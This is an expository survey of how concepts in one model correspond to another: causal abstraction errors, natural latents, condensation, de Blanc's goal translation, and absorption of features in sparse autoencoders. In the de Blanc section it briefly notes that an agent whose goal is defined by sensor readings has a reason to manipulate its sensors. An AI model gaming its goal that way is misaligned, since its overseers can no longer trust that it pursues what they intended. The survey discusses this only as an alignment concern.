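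An average can also hide errors that are rare and large. The paper therefore offers a third kind of measure, the probability that the gap is at least some chosen size. If people use the radiator 90 per cent of the time, a prediction of 20 is wrong by at least 1.5 degrees 10 per cent of the time, while a prediction of 21 is never wrong by that much.

### Exact models of an idealised world

We can also think of an approximate model as an exact model of a slightly different system. The prediction of 21 would be exact in an office where both heaters brought the room to 21 degrees. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* proves that when each coarse variable has its own group of fine-grained variables, we can always make the coarse model exact by changing only the fine-grained equations. Physicists explain the ideal gas law this way. They first pretend that molecules collide without friction or energy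 loss, and then replace the molecules' kinetic energy with temperature.

Sometimes we can't keep the fine-grained model and correct the coarse equations instead. Suppose Ann passes a message to Ben, who passes it to Cat. One coarse variable records what Ann and Cat have, and the other records what Ben has. Changing Ann's message changes Ben's, and changing Ben's changes Cat's, so each coarse variable affects the other. An exact model with these two variables would therefore need a causal loop, which the paper doesn't allow.

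### Errors in a chain of models

Exact transformations compose, so we can check a long chain of models one step at a time. With approximate ones, we need to know how the errors add up.

A small error in the fine-grained model can become a large one after coarse-graining. If the fine-grained model is wrong by at most α and the coarse model summarizes it exactly, the coarse model's error is at most kα, where k is the largest factor by which τ stretches the distance between the true and predicted states. Suppose τ adds up 100 quantities, and we measure fine-grained error by the largest error in any one of them. If each is too high by 0.1, the total is too high by 10, so k is 100. Thresholds can be worse because even a tiny error can change the coarse state. If "hot" means above 60 degrees, an error of 0.1 degrees can make the model classify a cup at 59.95 degrees as hot, and an error of 0.001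 degrees can do the same for a cup closer to 60.

Rischel and Weichwald studied the composition of abstraction errors in 2021. Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, prove a simple bound for an average error. If model B abstracts model A, and model C abstracts B, then

error(A to C) ≤ error(A to B) + error(B to C).

If ten steps each have an error of 0.01, the whole chain has an error of at most 0.1. Error is measured here by total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. The bound holds because the distance from A to C is never more than the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C, and because coarse-graining two distributions in the same way never moves them further apart. Total variation therefore has no stretching factor k, but only because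 it already treats a distribution certain of 59.95 degrees and one certain of 60.05 degrees as completely different.

The bound also assumes that each step is tested on the right mix of interventions. Suppose B predicts that heating always makes the office comfortable, which is true of the radiator and false of the fan heater. If testers use the radiator nine times in ten, the error from A to B is 0.1. Let C be an exact copy of B. If users of C choose the fan heater nine times in ten, the error from A to C is 0.9, although the two steps' errors add up to 0.1. Méloux and colleagues exclude such cases by requiring the distributions of interventions at the three levels to be compatible.

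### The abstract invariance condition

The two heaters differ by only two degrees, but when the versions of a coarse intervention have very different effects, no single prediction is close to all of them. Xia and Bareinboim (2025), in *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*, call the requirement that rules this out the "abstract invariance condition". It is a stricter form of conditional irrelevance that requires fine-grained values sharing a coarse value to have the same coarse effects in every context, and total cholesterol violates it.

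They illustrate it with two equally common insurance companies that offer three plans.

| Plan | Coarse value | Share of company 1's plans | Share of company 2's plans | Chance that a claim succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cheap | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 2 | Cheap | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 3 | Expensive | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

Plans 1 and 2 are both cheap but have very different effects, so "give this person a cheap plan" is ambiguous. Merging plans 1 and 3 would also violate the condition, even though they have the same chance of success, because in this model a particular claim could succeed under one and fail under the other.

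Xia and Bareinboim point out that researchers usually assume the condition and can rarely check it, since they don't have the true fine-grained model. Compressing images or other large data into a few numbers loses information, and the condition fails whenever the lost information affects something downstream.

### Projected abstractions

Their projected abstractions don't require the condition. The coarse model keeps "cheap or expensive" as a variable and treats which cheap plan it is as a random influence from outside the model. Setting the variable to "cheap" then means choosing a cheap plan at random.

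The result depends on the probabilities of that choice. Xia and Bareinboim use the frequencies with which the fine-grained versions already occur, given the variable's causes:

P(choose plan x) = P(x | the plan is cheap, the company).

At company 1, plan 1 makes up 0.4 of the 0.5 that are cheap, so the random choice picks it with probability 0.8. The chance of a successful claim after "set the plan to cheap" is therefore 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. At company 2 it is 0.26. Averaged over the two companies, it is 0.5. (The paper prints 0.596, because at that step it weights the companies 0.7 and 0.3 instead of equally.)

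The coarse model now needs a causal arrow from company to claim that the fine-grained model lacks. The company makes no difference to the claim once we know the exact plan, but it matters a great deal when we know only that the plan is cheap, because it affects which cheap plan the person has. Xia and Bareinboim give rules for adding such arrows and prove that the enlarged diagram captures exactly the constraints that hold among the coarse variables. Researchers can then apply standard methods to the coarse data to determine which causal effects they can estimate.

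Xia and Bareinboim also prove that a projected abstraction agrees with the fine-grained model on every coarse question, including counterfactual ones. This guarantee is weaker than it seems, because the assumed mix of cheap plans is part of what each coarse question means. A customer of company 1 who receives plan 2 has a 0.1 chance of a successful claim, but the coarse model gives 0.74. If a regulator made both companies offer plan 2 as their only cheap plan, the true chance would fall to 0.1 for cheap-plan customers at both companies. The assumption is reasonable for someone who expects cheap plans to keep being assigned as they are now, and they acknowledge that other choices are possible.

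### Handwritten digits

Xia and Bareinboim tested the method on coloured images of handwritten digits. In the first experiment, the digit affected the image, and the image affected a label for its colour. The coarse model recorded only whether the image was light or dark. A neural network without a direct arrow from digit to label couldn't learn the right answer however much data it had. When the arrow was included, the network's error fell as the data grew, and it did better than a network that worked with whole images.

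In the second experiment, digit and colour went together, so that zeros were usually red and fives cyan. A model had to generate three kinds of image:

- Images that happen to show a zero, which are red.
- Images after someone sets the digit to zero, which come in every colour because the intervention breaks the link.
- Images that showed a five, as they would have looked with a zero instead. These are cyan zeros.

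A network that learned only correlations produced the first kind of image correctly but failed on the other two. An earlier causal method produced decent images of all three kinds when it summarized each image in 16 numbers, but not when it used one bit. The projected method succeeded with one bit. A single bit can't encode the colour and the handwriting, so the method samples them from the distribution of images it has learned. Its images are therefore realistic examples of what an intervention could produce, not reconstructions of a particular image.

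### Which measures detect a wrong explanation?

In July 2026, Méloux and colleagues published a test of more than thirty measures of whether a coarse model validly explains a fine-grained one. They built ten simulated systems with known explanations, including gas molecules explained by the gas laws, individual predators and prey explained by population equations, a gene network, and an early microprocessor simulated at several levels of detail. For each system, they wrote the map τ by hand and also prepared invalid explanations.

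After scaling every measure from 0 to 1, they required an error score of at most 0.10 for valid explanations and at least 0.15 for invalid ones. They set these thresholds after seeing the scores. Measures based on causal abstraction separated the two groups best and applied to the most systems. Several information-theoretic measures gave high scores even to valid explanations.

Six smaller tests used explanations with errors that ordinary observation wouldn't reveal. In one, the system computes m = 2x and then z = m + 3. The wrong explanation has m = 3x and z = ⅔m + 3. Both give z = 2x + 3, but if we set m to 6, the system gives 9 and the explanation gives 7.

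Interchange-intervention accuracy, the usual score for neural networks, detected only two of the six errors, and it can't detect this one. If we swap in m from a run with x = 5, the system uses 10 and the explanation uses 15, but both output 13. Swaps only use values that some input produces, and for those values the two mistakes cancel out.

The paper's own family of measures, the causal abstraction error, was the only one to pass all six tests. It averages the gap over randomly chosen interventions, and it also randomly changes the fine-grained variables that the explanation leaves out, to check whether they are irrelevant. Without this check, the measure missed two errors. In one, the explanation ignored two switches, a and b, which could turn the output on whenever they had different values.

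About 30 interventions were enough to detect most of the invalid explanations, though the gas needed more. The number needed depends mainly on how rare the error is. If an explanation fails in one case in 1,000, we need about 3,000 random tests for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it fail. But its average error would be at most 0.001, far below the maximum allowed for a valid explanation.

These results support testing explanations by intervention, but they are weaker evidence for the new measure. The same researchers designed both the measure and the errors it was tested on. In most of the larger systems, the explanation left out no variables, so there was nothing for the additional check to detect. Only the logic circuit and the gene network really tested it. Méloux and colleagues also warn that the measure takes τ as given, so an explanation could still pass if τ were contrived to make it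 fit.

### When circumstances or actions change

An average error applies to one mix of contexts and interventions. If the mix changes but no case becomes more than c times as likely, the average error grows by at most a factor of c. In the office, raising use of the fan heater from 10 to 90 per cent makes it nine times as common, and the average error of the 20-degree prediction rises from 0.2 to 1.8 degrees, also by a factor of exactly nine. If a case never occurred before, no such c exists, and the old average puts no limit on the error in that case.

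A worst-case bound holds for any mix of the contexts and interventions on the list. It still holds if everyone switches to the fan heater, but it doesn't cover anything outside the list, such as an open window that the model leaves out or a wood stove that somebody installs next year.

Another of the six tests shows that even an error bound of zero can fail to hold for a new action. A variable M can be 0, 1, 2 or 3, but the system sets it only to 0 or 2, whatever the input. The output is on when M is at least 2. Under a wrong explanation, the output is on when M is at least 1. If people can change only the input, this explanation has zero error, both on average and in the worst case. But it predicts the wrong output if someone sets M to 1 directly.

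## Concepts that are hidden variables in someone's model

The criteria so far treat a concept as a function on a set of states that both models share. A coin's bias, its chance of landing heads, doesn't fit that description. Suppose a coin lands heads 620 times in 1,000 flips. Someone whose model includes bias will estimate it at about 0.62, but the flips don't determine it, because a coin with a bias of 0.61 or 0.63 could easily have produced them. The bias is a latent variable, a quantity used in a model to explain observations but not observed directly. Someone else might predict the flips equally well from how the coin's weight is distributed, without a variable for bias. The two models share the flips, but neither the bias nor the weight distribution is a function of them.

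Some statisticians doubt that hidden, or latent, variables are more than a convenience. *Cognitive Constructivism and the Epistemic Significance of Sharp Statistical Hypotheses* (2010) quotes Brian Everitt, who wrote in 1984 that latent variables will never be anything more than the observed variables contain. If he is right, a new model could match all our predictions and still have no counterpart for our concept. We therefore need to know when one person's latent variable can be computed from another's.

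### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give conditions that guarantee this. Alice and Bob each have a model of the same data, which come in two parts, X₁ and X₂. Alice's latent variable is A and Bob's is B. There are two assumptions:

- **Agreement.** Alice and Bob give the same probability to every combination of values of X₁ and X₂. They can disagree about everything else.
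- **Mediation.** In each model, X₁ and X₂ are independent given the latent, so the latent explains everything that the two parts have in common.

A latent satisfies a third condition, redundancy, if either part of the data is enough to work out its value:

A = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

The colour of a bicycle satisfies redundancy, because we can tell it from any of several small patches of a photograph of the bicycle. A latent that satisfies both mediation and redundancy is a natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell's standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. We can measure nearly the same temperature in widely separated regions of the gas, and once we know it, we can learn almost nothing about the arrangement of molecules in one region from the arrangement in another.

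Their main theorem is that any latent that mediates between the parts determines any latent that satisfies redundancy. Suppose we know the value of B. Then X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too. If A could still have two values, f₁(X₁) would sometimes give one while f₂(X₂) gave the other. But f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are always equal, so A can have only one value once we know B. The argument works in Bob's model even though A is Alice's variable, because Bob can compute f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) from the data, and he agrees with Alice about how likely the data are.

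Everitt's description therefore fits exact natural latents well. Any such latent is a function of the data, so the two agents share a set of states on which it is defined. It can also be recovered from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone, so it is a function of their common coarsening. An exact natural latent exists when X₁ and X₂ are independent given the common coarsening. In Svozil's example with eight states, "at most 4" could be recovered from either of two partitions. If the states are equally likely, it is a natural latent, because the two partitions share no other information.

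Most interesting cases are only approximate, so the theorem comes with error terms. Let m be the number of bits that X₁ and X₂ still share once we know B, and let r₁ and r₂ be the conditional entropies H(A | X₁) and H(A | X₂). Then

H(A | B) ≤ m + r₁ + r₂.

If we knew both B and X₁, at most r₁ bits of uncertainty about A would remain, so we need to bound how much information about A X₁ adds beyond what B provides. X₂ determines A to within r₂ bits, so X₁ can add at most the m bits it shares with X₂ given B, plus r₂. The uncertainty about A given B alone is therefore at most m + r₁ + r₂ bits. Wentworth and Lorell use one figure for both redundancy errors and write the bound as m + 2r.

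### Two batches of flips

Wentworth and Lorell apply the theorem to a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Carol flips it 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The two batches are X₁ and X₂, the bias is the mediating latent B, and A is the majority in the first batch.

The flips are independent given the bias, so m is 0. The first batch determines its own majority, so r₁ is 0. The second batch nearly always has the same majority, and it leaves an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about the first batch's majority. Most of this uncertainty comes from coins whose bias is within about 0.03 of one half.

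Wentworth and Lorell use 0.058 bits for both redundancy errors and conclude that the bias determines the majority to within about 0.12 bits. Tracking the two errors separately halves the bound to 0.058 bits, and the true figure is about 0.04. If Bob has never thought of bias but uses the distribution of the coin's weight, and this makes the two batches independent, then the weight distribution must also determine the majority to within 0.058 bits.

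The majority is not a natural latent, because it doesn't mediate between the batches. If the first batch contains 900 heads, we should expect about 900 in the second, but if we knew only the majority, we would just expect more than 500. The bias does mediate, but no finite number of flips determines it exactly. We could round it to make it easier to recover from one batch, but the rounded value would no longer explain everything that the batches share.

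Longer batches don't remove this difficulty. Doubling the number of flips narrows the estimate of the bias by a factor of about 1.4, or half a bit, so a second batch as long as the first always adds about that much information about the bias. Two batches of 1,000 flips share nearly 4 bits, so an error of half a bit is modest but not negligible. Wentworth and Lorell describe the bias of a die as an approximate natural latent, which is fair if we care about the bias only to limited precision.

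They also used a looser, "stochastic" version of redundancy, in which one part only has to give nearly as much information about the latent as both parts together. They conjectured that whenever a latent approximately meets the looser condition, some latent meets the stricter one with a comparable error. They published a proof, but Alfred and Jeremy report a fatal flaw in it in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*. The original post, *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, now has a note announcing a new proof a year later.

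How we divide the data also affects the errors. If we treat each of 1,000 die rolls as a separate part, a single roll gives little information about the bias, and the proven bound on the errors grows with the number of parts. Wentworth and Lorell therefore recommend dividing the rolls into two halves.

### Latents that do not carry over

Suppose two mints, North and South, produce equal numbers of coins with the same distribution of biases. Alice's latent records a coin's mint and its bias, while Bob's records only the bias. Given either latent, a coin's flips are independent, and Alice and Bob make identical predictions. The flips give no information about the mint, so the mint fails the redundancy condition completely. Knowing Bob's latent still leaves 1 full bit of uncertainty about the mint.

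Whether the mint fails depends on what counts as data. If we film both batches and the mint's stamp is visible in each film, either film alone reveals the mint. Any latent that makes the films independent must then determine the mint, so Bob can no longer leave it out.

A concept can also fail because it concerns only one part of the data. In the forum post *Natural Latents: The Concepts*, Alice draws random green and purple lines and sends Bob only the green ones, and he adds his own purple lines. The two pictures share only the green lines. Bob's picture gives no information about Alice's purple lines, so another model could leave them out and still explain everything the pictures have in common.

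Suppose Alice wants a guarantee that her latent A is a function of whichever latent Bob uses. Wentworth and Lorell prove that only a natural latent provides this guarantee. Bob could use X₁ as his latent, because X₁ and X₂ are trivially independent given X₁, so A must be a function of X₁. By the same argument, A must also be a function of X₂.

This is weaker than it may sound. A reader of the forum version of *Natural Latents* points out that the proof works only because the guarantee covers all possible Bobs. Few real models would use half of the raw data to explain the other half. A concept that fails redundancy may still be recoverable from the model Bob actually has. For example, Alice's mint would be recoverable if Bob happened to record mints too.

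### How much the guarantee covers

A more capable system will often predict better than people do, which seems to violate the agreement assumption. But small disagreements weaken the bound only slightly. A rule in Wentworth and Lorell's appendix implies that the bound on H(A | B) grows by at most the Kullback–Leibler divergence between Alice's and Bob's probabilities for the data. This divergence is the average number of extra bits needed to record the data with a code designed for the wrong probabilities. If it is 0.1 bits, the bound grows by at most 0.1 bits.

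Large disagreements are harder to handle. If Bob can see how Carol's thumb strikes the coin, he may predict each flip almost perfectly, and his probabilities will be very different from Alice's. Wentworth and Lorell only need agreement about two parts of the world, so we could look for other parts, or compare the probabilities Bob would give before seeing the thumb. But either approach limits the guarantee to matters where the better model has no advantage.

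The theorem also guarantees only that some function from B to A exists. Bob could encrypt the coin's bias with a fixed key and use the result as his latent. It would mediate just as well and still determine the majority, but nobody without the key could read it. In reply to a related question, Wentworth and Lorell say that a natural latent is the smallest mediator, because every other mediator contains all of its information. They expect that systems with limited capacity will pass information between their parts in something like this minimal form. This makes latents with extra information less likely, but it doesn't rule out encrypted ones, since reversibly encrypting a natural latent doesn't add information. They acknowledge that agents would still have the hard task of working out which words refer to which latents.

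### Condensation

A natural latent is a single variable, but a model of the world needs many. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, published in 2025, compares whole systems of latents. It starts from a list of given variables, which we can think of as questions, and addresses how best to organize the information needed to answer them.

*Condensation* (Demski, 2025) compares the problem to running an information desk. A clerk keeps information in notebooks, each labelled with the questions it helps to answer. The notebooks labelled with a given question must together be enough to answer it. When a visitor asks several questions at once, the clerk fetches every notebook labelled with any of them. The aim is to minimize the amount of text the clerk fetches. The notebooks represent latents, and the questions on a notebook's label are that latent's scope.

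For a set of questions S, the cost is

score(S) = Σ H(L | latents with wider scope), summing over every latent L whose scope overlaps S.

We condition on latents whose scope strictly contains L's, because the clerk always fetches them with L and can use them to interpret it. The score can't be lower than the joint entropy of the answers. A perfect condensation reaches this minimum for every set of questions.

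In a small example from *Elementary condensation* (Kirchner, 2026), a fair coin chooses a topic, animals or tools. Each of three words is then drawn at random from that topic ("cat" or "dog" for animals, "hammer" or "saw" for tools). The questions are which three words were drawn. The table gives the number of bits fetched and adds a fully merged notebook for comparison.

| Organization | One word | Two words | Three words |
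|---|---|---|---|
| A separate notebook for each word | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Everything in one notebook | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| A shared notebook for the topic, plus one for each word | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Lowest possible | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Separate notebooks repeat the topic, and with a single notebook the clerk has to fetch irrelevant words. Only the third arrangement reaches the minimum in every column. If we mislabel its topic notebook so that it covers only the second and third words, the first word's notebook has to repeat the topic, and a question about the first two words again requires 4 bits.

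### What two condensations share

If Alice and Bob both have perfect condensations of the same variables, their latents correspond, but not always one by one. Suppose both have a notebook for the topic. Alice's notebook for the first word records whether it is in {cat, hammer} or {dog, saw}, and Bob's records whether it is in {cat, saw} or {dog, hammer}. Neither record determines the other, but if we also know the topic, either one determines the word and therefore the other record. By Eisenstat's theorem, for any scope, the latents in Alice's system with that scope or a wider one are together a function of the corresponding latents in Bob's, and vice versa.

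Gillen and Chiang (2026) describe natural latents as a special case of condensation in *A summary of condensation and its relation to natural latents*. The topic is an exact natural latent for the three words because any one word reveals it and the words are independent once we know it. From any natural latent, we can build a condensation by giving the latent a notebook labelled with every question and giving each variable its own notebook. If the natural latent is approximate, this construction at most doubles the error.

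Perfect condensation requires each latent to be a function of any single variable in its scope, a strict condition similar to redundancy. Demski points out that even approximately perfect condensations don't always exist. One counterexample uses two fair coins and three questions, which are whether the first is heads, whether the second is heads, and whether they differ. The answers together contain only 2 bits, because any two determine the third. But no two answers share any information, so a perfect condensation could have no shared latents, and three separate latents would contain 3 bits instead of 2.

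Eisenstat's more general theorem covers imperfect condensations, where some information about a concept may end up in latents with slightly different scopes. We may then need a somewhat larger collection of Bob's latents to recover Alice's. Eisenstat (2026), in *Research directions in condensation*, uses a tree to show why a one-to-one match can fail. One latent might describe the tree's position and overall shape, and others the details of its branches. For a clean match, we should be able to recover the tree latent from a sample of points that misses any one branch. This works for twigs, but a branch that makes up a third of the tree is part of its overall shape, so a sample that misses it would not be enough to recover the tree latent.

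He expects a weaker correspondence in such cases. Suppose a walker steps left or right at random, and Alice and Bob each record the walker's position at certain times and infer the rest of the path from those records. If they choose different times, none of Alice's records matches one of Bob's exactly. But we can estimate one of hers with reasonable confidence from a few of Bob's taken shortly before and after it. Similarly, a human concept might correspond to a few variables in another model taken together, but not to any single one.

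Demski raises two further objections. Condensation ignores computation time, so a clerk can take arbitrarily long to decode a notebook. Demski also finds the rule for fetching notebooks artificial and hard to justify except by the results it makes possible. If clerks could choose which notebooks to fetch, and storage were not penalized, the best strategy would be to write a separate compressed answer for every question, and shared concepts would disappear. He suggests penalizing storage as well as retrieval, which would favor shared notebooks again, but nobody has worked out whether the correspondence would still hold.

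Natural latents also depend on the choice of given variables, and Demski notes that dividing observations into variables already imposes a conceptual frame. He replies in part that the given variables need not be raw observations. They can be concepts that both agents already have, and the latents can then be concepts that aren't definable in those terms. This helps agents who already share some concepts find more, but it doesn't explain how they came to share the first ones.

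There is little evidence from real systems. Kirchner computed condensation scores for features of small language models but did not test whether two models with good scores agree on their concepts.

### Carrying a goal into a new model

Neither theory covers what to do when a concept has no exact counterpart. An agent whose goal depends on such a concept still has to act, which is the ontology identification problem in practice. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) proposes finding the closest match between the old and new models and using it to translate the goal.

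Both models have a finite number of hidden states. The agent's action and the current state give the probabilities of the next state, and the state gives the probabilities of what the agent's sensors detect. A map φ sends each state of the new model to a probability distribution over states of the old one. If U is the value that the goal gives to each old state, the value of a new state s is the average

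Σ φ(t | s) U(t), summing over the old states t.

To choose φ, de Blanc also introduces a map ψ in the other direction and looks for the pair that best meets two requirements:

1. **The dynamics should agree.** We translate a new state into the old model, predict the result of an action there, and translate back with ψ. This should give nearly the same probabilities as predicting the result in the new model. The same should hold if we start from the old model.
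2. **The sensors should agree.** A state and its translation should lead to similar predictions about what the agent will detect.

He measures the mismatch as the sum of Kullback–Leibler divergences over all states and actions, and minimizes it. This method is related to lumpability, which requires the coarse state to predict its own future exactly, but it is approximate and works in both directions.

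His example is an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four locations and wants to stand at the right end. It can move left or right and can detect whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five locations. The table shows the translation that the search produced, along with a second possible goal, standing at the old third location.

| New location | Old location | Value if the goal is the right end | Value if the goal is the old third location | Chance of returning to the same location after translating there and back |
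|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | 0.5 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.72 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 |

The first goal carries over as hoped. The second is less clear, because the old third location was both two steps from the left end and one step from the right end. The map gives more weight to the new fourth location, but someone who meant "two steps from the left end" would want the middle. De Blanc concludes that we can nearly recover the initial information after translating to the new model and back, which is true at the ends but not in the middle.

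He calls the method ad hoc and too slow for large models. It also assumes that the agent's sensors, actions and time steps stay the same. Even in the corridor, the search often stopped at inferior solutions, and he reports the best of ten attempts. He proposes the method anyway because the obvious alternative, defining goals by what the agent's sensors detect, gives the agent a reason to manipulate the sensors.

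Another weakness is that the search always returns a map, even between unrelated models. We can partly guard against this by checking how much mismatch remains and refusing to translate when it is large, although de Blanc gives no threshold.

A small mismatch does not guarantee that the map is correct either, because the method uses only the structure of the models. Suppose both models distinguish a real diamond from a fake one, but the two diamonds produce the same sensor readings and respond in the same way to every action. A map that swaps them has the same score as the correct map, so an agent that wanted to protect the real diamond could end up protecting the fake. A new sensor or action that distinguished the diamonds would give the two maps different scores, but only if the old model already included its effects.

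## Do finer features in neural networks split human concepts cleanly?

De Blanc's method starts from two models whose states we can list. Nobody has such a list for a large language model, whose state at each layer is a long string of numbers. Researchers first need a tool that turns those numbers into candidate concepts they can compare with human ones.

### Dictionaries of features

One popular tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites another network's activity as a few active features from a large dictionary. Each feature i has a direction dᵢ and an activation fᵢ(x), which is zero for most inputs. Adding up the active features should nearly reproduce the original values x:

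x ≈ b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + …, where b is a constant.

Training minimizes the squared error of this reconstruction plus λ times the total activation, so a larger λ makes fewer features fire. Researchers choose the dictionary size, which sets how fine the description is. They then name each feature by looking at the texts on which it fires. Many papers call these features "latents", but unlike the latent variables of the previous section, they are functions of the network's values.

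### One feature becomes several

In a larger dictionary, several narrower features often replace a broad one. Researchers call this feature splitting. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) cites a feature for base64, a way of writing data as text, which split in a larger dictionary into three features, for letters, digits and encoded ASCII text. If the broad feature fires exactly when at least one of the narrow ones does, the narrow features together refine it, and we can recover it as their union.

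Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, measured splitting on the first letter of a word, where the right answer is known. They used published dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 features for the language model Gemma-2-2B. In one dictionary, one feature fired on words starting with a lowercase "l" and another on those starting with a capital "L". To detect such splits, they trained a probe on the best single feature, then the best two, and so on. They counted a split whenever an extra feature raised the probe's F1 score by more than 0.03. This score is 1 when the probe finds every word starting with that letter and no others. For "L", the second feature added about 0.08 and each later one less than 0.01.

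Some concepts split less cleanly. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a yes-or-no variable for the order of the two names in sentences like "Anna and Ben went to the market" was spread over at least ten features in GPT-2 small. Each feature fired on a small set of prompts, and these sets barely overlapped and had no evident meaning. The concept may still be a function of the features, but that function is a list of cases, like Fodor's list of the physical forms of money.

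### Why "short" stopped starting with S

One of the Gemma dictionaries has a feature that seems to mean "starts with S", with an F1 score of 0.81. It doesn't fire on the word "short", although the model can spell that word. A feature for the word "short" fires instead.

Chanin and colleagues asked the model for the first letter of "short" and switched off the active features one at a time. Switching off the "short" feature reduced the model's preference for S far more than switching off any other. After they removed the part of that feature's direction that pointed towards "starts with S", switching it off no longer had a significant effect. The "short" feature had taken over representing the first letter, an effect they call feature absorption.

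The penalty on activation explains this. The table compares two small dictionaries, each with one feature for "starts with S" and another for "short".

| Input | Without absorption (S, "short") | With absorption (S, "short") |
|---|---|---|
| "short" | 1, 1 | 0, 1 |
| Another word starting with S | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Any other word | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

With absorption, the "short" feature's direction is the sum of the two original directions, so the dictionary reconstructs the network's values perfectly with or without absorption. If 5 per cent of inputs are "short" and 20 per cent are other words starting with S, the average total activation is 0.30 without absorption and 0.25 with it. Chanin and colleagues prove that the loss falls steadily as absorption increases in this set-up. They also trained an autoencoder on artificial data with these frequencies, and it absorbed the broad feature. When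 the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all of them correctly.

The basic test can't detect this problem, because both dictionaries divide the inputs into the same three cells. "Starts with S" is still recoverable, but it now means "either feature fires". In a real dictionary, that definition would also have to include every other word feature that had absorbed the letter. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) defines absorption similarly, as a positive probability that an input falls under the narrow concept while the broad concept's feature does not fire.

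Constructive abstraction requires each concept to have a variable of its own. Absorption violates this because "starts with S" and "short" both depend on the "short" feature. In the small example, a linear translation fixes the problem by adding the second activation to the first, which recovers the original S feature, but we have to know which features to add.

The loss matters when someone intervenes on the concept. Chanin and colleagues tried to change the first letter the model reported by setting the feature for the true letter to zero and the feature for a random new letter to its usual value. With the best dictionaries, the edit had a substantial effect on average, but it changed the answer completely for some words and not at all for others. Absorption could explain the failures, because setting a feature to zero does nothing if it is already zero, but other explanations are possible.

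### How common absorption is

To measure absorption, Chanin and colleagues looked for words where a linear probe could identify the first letter from the network's own activations, but none of the features for that letter fired. They counted a word only if some other feature pointed at least slightly towards the letter's direction and switching it off had a much larger effect than switching off any of the others. The absorption rate is the number of words counted divided by the number of words starting with that letter that the probe identified correctly.

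"A is for Absorption" reports absorption in every dictionary tested, including hundreds of published ones and others trained for the study on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. The rate was higher in larger dictionaries and in those where fewer features were active at once. A finer description can therefore make a broad concept's own feature less reliable. The network still represented the concept, since the linear probe outperformed the best single features in every dictionary.

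The rate is probably an underestimate, because it leaves out cases where several features share the absorption or where the broad feature still fires weakly. In another artificial example, where the narrow feature occurred with the broad one 95 per cent of the time and alone otherwise, the broad feature's activation fell from 1 to 0.67 when both were present. The measure also stops working at layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B, where the model has already moved the information about the letter to a later position in the text.

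A more serious limitation is that the published rates describe only the first-letter task, as *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* points out. First letters are unusual concepts because they have exact definitions and any common word might have a feature that absorbs them. Chanin and colleagues worry about features that are supposed to track bias or deception, but we can't infer from their rates how often those features miss a case.

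### Whether larger dictionaries only subdivide

Leask and colleagues trained eight dictionaries for one layer of GPT-2 small, with between 768 and 98,304 features. They compared features across dictionaries by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, and counted a similarity above 0.7 as a match. In the dictionary with 1,536 features, 657 had no match in the smallest dictionary. One of these fired on the phrase "make sure", and the closest features in the smallest dictionary had a similarity to it of about 0.3.

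Adding the unmatched features to the smallest dictionary reduced its reconstruction error by almost 10 per cent, so those features contained information that the dictionary had missed. Chance differences in training don't explain the result, because 94 per cent of features had a match when two dictionaries were the same size.

New features don't prevent refinement, as long as the larger dictionary keeps all the old distinctions. But Leask and colleagues also found features in larger dictionaries that resembled several smaller ones combined. In their example, a small dictionary might have three features for colours and three for shapes, so two fire for a blue square. A larger one could have nine features, one for each combination of colour and shape, so only one fires. Both divide the coloured shapes into the same nine cells, but in the larger dictionary "blue" is a union of three features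 rather than a single feature.

They trained a second autoencoder on the directions of 49,152 features to look for such combinations in a real dictionary. It broke a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included science, famous people and German. The language model GPT-4o-mini, given descriptions of a feature's parts, picked the right feature from five options 73 per cent of the time, against 20 per cent for guessing. But the parts accounted for only 55 per cent of the variation in the directions, so the decomposition is far from complete.

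Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size gives a unique and complete list of indivisible features, and recommend choosing the size to suit the task. Shalizi and Moore similarly argue that people choose which questions to ask about a gas.

Comparing directions can also miss changes in when a feature fires. In the small example of absorption, the S feature has the same direction in both dictionaries but fires on different inputs, so the two versions would count as a perfect match even though one no longer covers "short". The comparison also concerns the reconstruction of a single layer, so it can't show whether a feature predicts its own later values, as the dynamic criterion requires.

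### Nested dictionaries as a remedy

A Matryoshka autoencoder contains several nested dictionaries of features. Training pushes the first few features to reconstruct the network's values as well as they can by themselves, and does the same for each larger group that includes them. If "starts with S" is in the first group and "short" is not, the first group has to reconstruct the values for the word "short" without the "short" feature, so training encourages the S feature to fire on that word.

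*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) tests this on artificial data with a known tree of features. The standard autoencoder absorbed the broad features, while the nested one recovered them. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that nested dictionaries substantially reduced absorption and splitting in tests on Gemma-2-2B but did not eliminate them.

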